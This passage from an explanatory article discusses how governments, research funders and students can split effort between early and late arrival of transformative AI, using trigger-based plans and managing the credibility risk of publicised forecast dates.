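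Diminishing returns are a reason to prepare for both early and late arrival. If each doubling of effort adds the same amount of value, as Cotton-Barratt assumed, the best split matches the shares in the table, with 43% of the budget going to early arrival, because an extra hour is then worth the same whether it goes to early or late arrival. If returns diminish more slowly, with value growing as the square root of effort, the best early share is 36%.

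Getting the split exactly right matters much less than giving both scenarios a substantial share. Under the doubling rule, dividing the budget evenly instead of 43 to 57 is about as bad for the planner as losing 1% of it. Putting only 10% into early arrival is about as bad as losing 30%. She can therefore start without knowing whether the true ratio is two or four.

She needs to avoid counting the same advantage twice. If she chose a ratio of three partly because few people work on early arrival, she has already allowed for that shortage and shouldn't raise the early share again for the same reason. A cleaner approach is to base the ratio on how concrete the work is and how much danger it could remove, then consider separately what other people are doing.

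### A government

A government can base different policies on different arrival dates, which makes the choice easier. Sarma and colleagues recommend that security measures assume the earlier plausible dates, since being caught unprepared would be far worse than building the means to test AI too soon. Support for research and training should continue at a steady pace regardless of the forecasts, because stopping and starting is expensive. Help for displaced workers can wait for evidence of job losses, but the government needs to prepare the systems that deliver it beforehand, because it takes years to pass laws and set up retraining and benefits that workers can take from job to job.

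Preparing too much can also do harm. Hasty rules can favour big companies over small ones, block open-source development and make it harder to use AI to defend against attacks. They can also discourage research, and no one can count the discoveries lost as a result. A government should therefore be more willing to spend money early on gathering knowledge than to impose early restrictions that would be hard to undo.

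Some investments are useful no matter when AI transforms the world. Sarma and colleagues list technical staff, the ability to test AI systems, ways of tracking their progress, and forums where countries can coordinate. A testing team hired in 2027 would be useful whether the transformation came in 2029 or 2050.

Other projects make sense only if there is time. Ord notes that it would be pointless for Europe to start building its own advanced AI if transformative AI is two years away, but that this could be the most important thing to do if it is ten years away. A European government that considers both dates plausible might pay for the first stages and decide on the rest later.

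### A research funder

Money and people may be most useful on different dates. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), by MacAskill and Mia Taylor, compares worlds in which AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. They argue that the benefit of preventing an AI takeover depends partly on how good the future would be afterwards. By their rough estimates, that future would be more valuable if automation came by 2035 rather than 2027, by 29% for Taylor and 54% for MacAskill, mainly because a few people are more likely to seize power if it comes early. Both rate the 2045 future lower than the 2035 one, largely because they expect authoritarian governments to have more influence by then.

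Suppose the two dates are equally likely, and someone could cut the risk of a takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 case. She should therefore focus on 2027 only if she could cut the risk in that case by at least 1.3 to 1.5 points or so. MacAskill and Taylor think experienced researchers and policymakers who can start at once may well meet that condition. They doubt that funders do, because new projects and newly trained researchers couldn't absorb tens of billions of dollars so quickly. For work on improving the future after a takeover has been avoided, they tentatively favour planning for about 2045. They also say they might have ranked the dates differently if they had made their estimates on another day.

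Even a funder planning for 2035 has reasons to spend some of her money sooner. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* compares the best spending schedule in its model with spending at a constant rate. For a problem of medium difficulty, the best schedule did at least 39% better when the median date for AGI was 2030, but only 12% better when it was 2050. Strategies that worked reasonably well across many possible worlds also involved faster spending. The model handles other people's research poorly, which matters most for late AGI dates. But a funder who wants hundreds of good researchers to support in 2035 has to pay for their training well before then.

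She should also balance the combined portfolio rather than her own. Suppose other funders already spend $60 million on early arrival and $40 million on late arrival, and she has $100 million. For 43% of the combined $200 million to go to early arrival, she should spend about $26 million on it and $74 million on late arrival. If the others had spent almost nothing on early arrival, she should spend most of her money there.

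### A student

Trevor Levin, writing in Multiplier, considers someone deciding whether to take a master's degree in public policy from January 2027 to December 2028. The degree would make her 40% more effective each year until 2036 and make no difference after that. If she plans only for a median date at the end of 2033, the options tie, because seven years of work without the degree equals five years at 1.4 times the effect with it.

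Levin then asks when the most important decisions about AI will be made, and uses Greenblatt's estimates: 15% before 2029, 25% from 2029 to 2032, 20% from 2033 to 2036 and 40% later. By studying, she would lose the first 15 points but gain 18 (40% of the next 45), so the degree comes out slightly ahead.

The result reverses once Levin allows for how much one person can achieve in each period. He assumes that, compared with 2029–2036, work matters three times as much if the key decisions come before 2029 and a third as much if they come after 2036. The weights become 44%, 24%, 19% and 13%. The degree now loses her 44 points and gains her only about 17, so she should take the job.

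Levin says his multipliers could be totally wrong, but taking the job is still better with any early multiplier above 1.2. With a multiplier of three, the degree would have to roughly double her effectiveness to be worthwhile. The assumption that she can get a useful job now is more doubtful. If no one will hire her without the degree, she gives up very little by studying. 80,000 Hours' *Why AGI could be here soon and what you can do* advises people at the start of their careers to take an entry-level job or fellowship if they can, and otherwise to spend one to three years building skills.

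Longer training is harder to justify. *Policy career planning in the age of imminent* calls a six-year doctorate "insane" if the next one to four years are critical. But *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines* argues that how well the doctorate suits the person usually matters more than the median date. Both can be right, because the first assumes the critical years are close and the second is about people who are unsure. On Ord's probabilities, a student with an exceptional gift for research could still sensibly start a doctorate, but one who mainly wants the qualification probably shouldn't.

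Some students have acted on predictions that AGI will arrive soon. Futurism's *AGI In the Sky* describes Alice Blair, who enrolled at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2023 and left because she feared that AGI might kill her before she could graduate. She now works as a technical writer at the Center for AI Safety and has no plans to go back. Her choice is easier to defend than leaving without a job would have been, because she is doing relevant work now. A student can also ask for a leave of absence, as Levin did from his master's. That student gives up little and can return if AGI arrives later.

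An individual doesn't have to prepare for every date, as long as someone is preparing for each. Delaney suggests that people in AI companies and key government posts should concentrate on very early arrival and high-school students on later dates, even if they all have the same forecast.

### Plans with triggers

A planner can keep some decisions open by writing down in advance what evidence would change her plans. Switching from work that suits an early arrival to work that suits a late one is generally easier than the reverse, because a late arrival leaves time to adjust. Building a movement or a research field is an exception, since nobody can make up for lost years at the end.

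Sarma and colleagues suggest two triggers for rethinking plans that assume a late date. One is AI completing, on its own, software projects that last several weeks, and the other is AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. The first shows how hard it is to word a trigger well, because AI can already do months of work on software that is easy to check but often fails at research tasks that take a person a few hours. Officials who had adopted this trigger could disagree for months about whether AI had met it.

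Sarma and colleagues warn against triggers that automatically set off a response. AI has passed professional exams and reached top scores on tests meant to stay difficult for years, but policy did not change dramatically after any of these events. A more realistic trigger would start a review with a deadline. For example, a ministry could commit to taking draft security rules to the cabinet within 30 days if outside evaluators find that AI has more than doubled the pace of progress at two companies. The rules would already be written, so ministers would only have to decide whether to use them.

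The trigger also has to leave enough time to act. If a new benefit system takes three years to build and mass job losses would come within a year of the warning, the government has to start at least two years before the warning. It could design the system and pass the law now, and make only the payments depend on the trigger. A student might similarly apply for jobs and degrees at the same time, and enrol only if she has no good job offer by the summer.

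### When a publicised date passes quietly

Public warnings about early arrival carry a risk that private preparation doesn't. If campaigners publicize a single year and transformative AI doesn't arrive then, the public may dismiss them and everyone associated with them. Ord expects some of this in 2027 because of how the press reported *AI 2027*. If transformative AI then arrived in 2035, the people who had thought about it longest might have lost much of their influence by the time governments needed their advice.

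This can happen even when the warning was sound, since an event with a 20% chance usually doesn't happen. Cotton-Barratt noted in 2015 that such a chance tends to look even smaller in hindsight, once people understand why the event didn't happen. He thought fear of looking silly probably discouraged people from working on early arrival, but that too much confident work focused on early arrival could make it harder to win attention for later dates.

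A 20% chance of something this serious is worth a public warning. One reader commenting on Ord's essay thought *AI 2027* should have used a later and safer year. Another replied that it can be prudent to warn people about a serious risk that may come much sooner than they expect, even if it probably won't. Including the odds in the warning reduces this disagreement. When a reader asked Ord how to explain a wide forecast to ordinary people, he suggested saying that leading forecasters can't rule out arrival before 2030 and think it will probably happen before 2040.

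That sentence would remain credible if nothing dramatic happened in 2027 or 2029, and it gives listeners a reason to prepare now. Campaigners who have already publicised a year can limit the damage to their credibility by saying, before that year ends, how likely they thought it was that nothing would happen. If they wait until the following January to explain that they only ever gave their prediction a 40% chance, few people will believe them.
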